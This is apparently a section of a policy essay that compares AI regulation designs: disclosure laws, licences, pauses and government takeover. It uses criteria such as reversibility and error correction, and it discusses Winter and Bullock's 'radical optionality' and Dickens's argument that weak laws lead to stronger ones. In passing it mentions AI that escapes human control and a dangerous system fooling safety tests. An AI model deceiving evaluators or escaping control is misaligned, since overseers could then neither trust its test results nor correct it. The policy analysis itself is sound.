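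The Montreal Protocol had harmful side effects, and governments later dealt with them. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that someone was making a banned CFC again. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

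Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. But a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a government that gives up a powerful AI system has no substitute with the same military value. AI rules are more like drug approval in that officials have to judge each new product before they know what it can do, and wrongly refusing one does harm that nobody sees.

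### Criteria for when the probabilities are guesses

With so little to go on, a legislator may do better to examine the features of a design that make backfire more or less likely. The cases in earlier sections suggest six:

- **Coverage.** Does the rule bind everyone who could create the danger, including foreign developers and companies that use a model only internally?
- **Visibility.** Will outsiders know more about frontier development than they would have without the rule?
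- **Barriers to entry.** Does the rule keep competitors out, and does the public get any safety in return?
- **Reversibility.** Can the government undo the policy, and can it undo the consequences?
- **Limits on power.** Who gains discretion over developers, and can anyone overrule them?
- **Correcting errors.** Would officials find out that the rule was failing, and could they change it in time?

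Analysts have to ask the same questions about the default, or they repeat the nirvana fallacy by comparing a real regulation with an idealized default. A licence may give officials too much discretion, but without one, a few chief executives have that discretion instead. Disclosure laws can miss important accidents, but a developer with no legal duty to report may report nothing.

Adding up a score would also be a mistake, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones. The last three questions deserve particular weight when the estimates are poor. A wrong guess wastes a year or two if the policy is easy to reverse and its failures are easy to see, but it may last indefinitely if the policy gives permanent power to people who control the evidence.

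Winter and Bullock note that regulatory systems tend to be harder to undo than people expect, and that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. A law that only Congress can correct should therefore count as hard to reverse, even if its drafters promise to revisit it.

### The value of keeping options open

When a decision is hard to reverse, it can be worth waiting for better information. The value of waiting depends on what the government does in the meantime.

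Suppose frontier AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. A permanent licence would cut the risk by 4 points if AI is very dangerous, but would add 3 points if it is only slightly dangerous, by weakening careful developers. Passing the licence now therefore reduces the risk by half a point on average. The government could instead require reports for two years, learn how dangerous AI is, and pass the licence only if AI is very dangerous. The late licence might then cut the risk by 3 points instead of 4, but the average reduction would be 1.5 points, three times as much as from passing it now.

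If the government waits without collecting any information, it gains nothing. After two years it still doesn't know which case it is in, and a late licence would be equally likely to help or harm by 3 points. If the danger arrives so quickly that a late licence could cut the risk by less than 1 point, the government should act at once, even with poor information.

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights, and higher pay for experts. They also want agencies to be able to update the legal definition of a frontier model without a new statute. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so they think a government that waits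 until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Because the burden is so small and the stakes are so high, they would accept a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless.

That reasoning works for wasted money, but it doesn't cover measures that might do harm. Winter and Bullock address this in their reply to the objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They argue that reporting and testing are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies that do them. They deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. This is a sensible limit, although supervision by the White House would not have helped in that dispute.

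Supporters of a pause can also argue that stopping development keeps options open. Letting it continue closes some options, because nobody can recall published model weights or undo the release of an AI system that has escaped human control. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. That is a reason not to expect a treaty, but it doesn't show that continued development keeps more options open.

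### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. Winter and Bullock reject such a treaty, but he supports many of the same modest laws they do. He expects these laws to do little directly against AI that pursues the wrong goals, because a system able to kill everyone could also fool a safety test. He thinks they help mainly by making stronger laws possible. Regulators need to know who can build advanced AI before they can restrict it, and published tests and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that the public hears about frightening behaviour in time.

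He calls whistleblower protection a "free win", though a small one. He thinks making companies publish safety frameworks adds little because most leading developers already do, and requiring them to follow their frameworks might encourage them to write ones that commit them to nothing. He can't see what a requirement to announce large training runs would achieve without limits on those runs. Winter and Bullock would answer that officials learn how to handle such information by receiving it.

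Dickens acknowledges that he has little evidence for his main argument. In the cases he found, strong rules followed weak ones only some of the time, and even then a change in public opinion may have caused both the weak and the strong rules. The best research he found is a 1983 review of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. The studies also tested individuals, and a legislature facing lobbyists may behave quite differently.

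A weak law could also make a stronger one less likely by leaving legislators satisfied, which Dickens calls regulation fatigue. Suppose a disclosure law directly cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a strong law would cut it by 4. If the disclosure law lowers the chance of the strong law by more than 2.5 percentage points, it does more harm than good. If it raises that chance by 10 points, its indirect benefit is four times its direct one. In both cases the indirect effect is larger than the direct one, but nobody has measured how AI laws affect the chance of later ones.

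American states offer a little evidence. Illinois required audits after California and New York had passed weaker laws, which fits Dickens's hope that weak laws lead to stronger ones better than his fear that they make stronger ones less likely. But the Hugging Face break-in and the other accidents of 2026 could also explain why politicians became more willing to act.

He also worries that campaigning for weak rules takes time away from campaigning for strong ones. This concern matters more for how activists should spend their time than for how legislators should vote. Dickens says that no stronger bill was competing with the California and New York laws.

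### Four designs compared

The table applies the six criteria to typical versions of four policies. Each entry describes the change from the likely future without the policy.

| | Disclosure law | Licence | Unilateral pause | Government takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Large developers that sell in the country | The same, and it can block a model | Domestic developers only | Domestic developers only |
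| **Visibility** | Rises | Rises for the regulator, but may fall if the duty starts at release | May fall if work moves abroad | Falls sharply if the project is secret |
| **Barriers to entry** | Low | High if approval is slow | High, while existing products stay on sale | Complete |
| **Reversibility** | Easy to repeal | Hard once an agency and an industry depend on it | Easy to end, but a lost lead is hard to recover | Very hard |
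| **Limits on power** | Officials gain little power | Depends on clear standards and quick appeals | Good if it has no exemptions | Weak, since the project's leaders answer to few people |
| **Correcting errors** | Good if someone reads the reports | Moderate, because wrongful refusals are hard to see | Poor, because researchers get no new models to study | Poor, because critics need a security clearance |

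A disclosure law could increase risk in few ways other than regulation fatigue. But it can't stop a dangerous model, so someone who thinks the danger is close has good reason to want stronger regulation.

The licence's results depend most on details that aren't in the table. If the law sets clear standards, applies from the time a developer starts using a model internally, and gives developers a quick appeal, most of the doubtful entries improve. If officials can refuse a model for any reason and take a year to decide, the licence combines high barriers with wide discretion.

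For a pause, coverage matters most, but a pause shorter than the country's lead can be safe despite the poor entries in its column. The table doesn't account for a pause's length, so a three-month pause and a two-year pause get the same entries.

A government takeover does badly on nearly every criterion, so its supporters need strong evidence that the default is worse. A single secure project might be less dangerous if foreign spies were stealing every new model and private companies couldn't stop them, or if competing developers were about to release something they couldn't control. The criteria would then help decide the terms of the takeover. For example, a fixed end date would make it easier to reverse without weakening the security that justified it.
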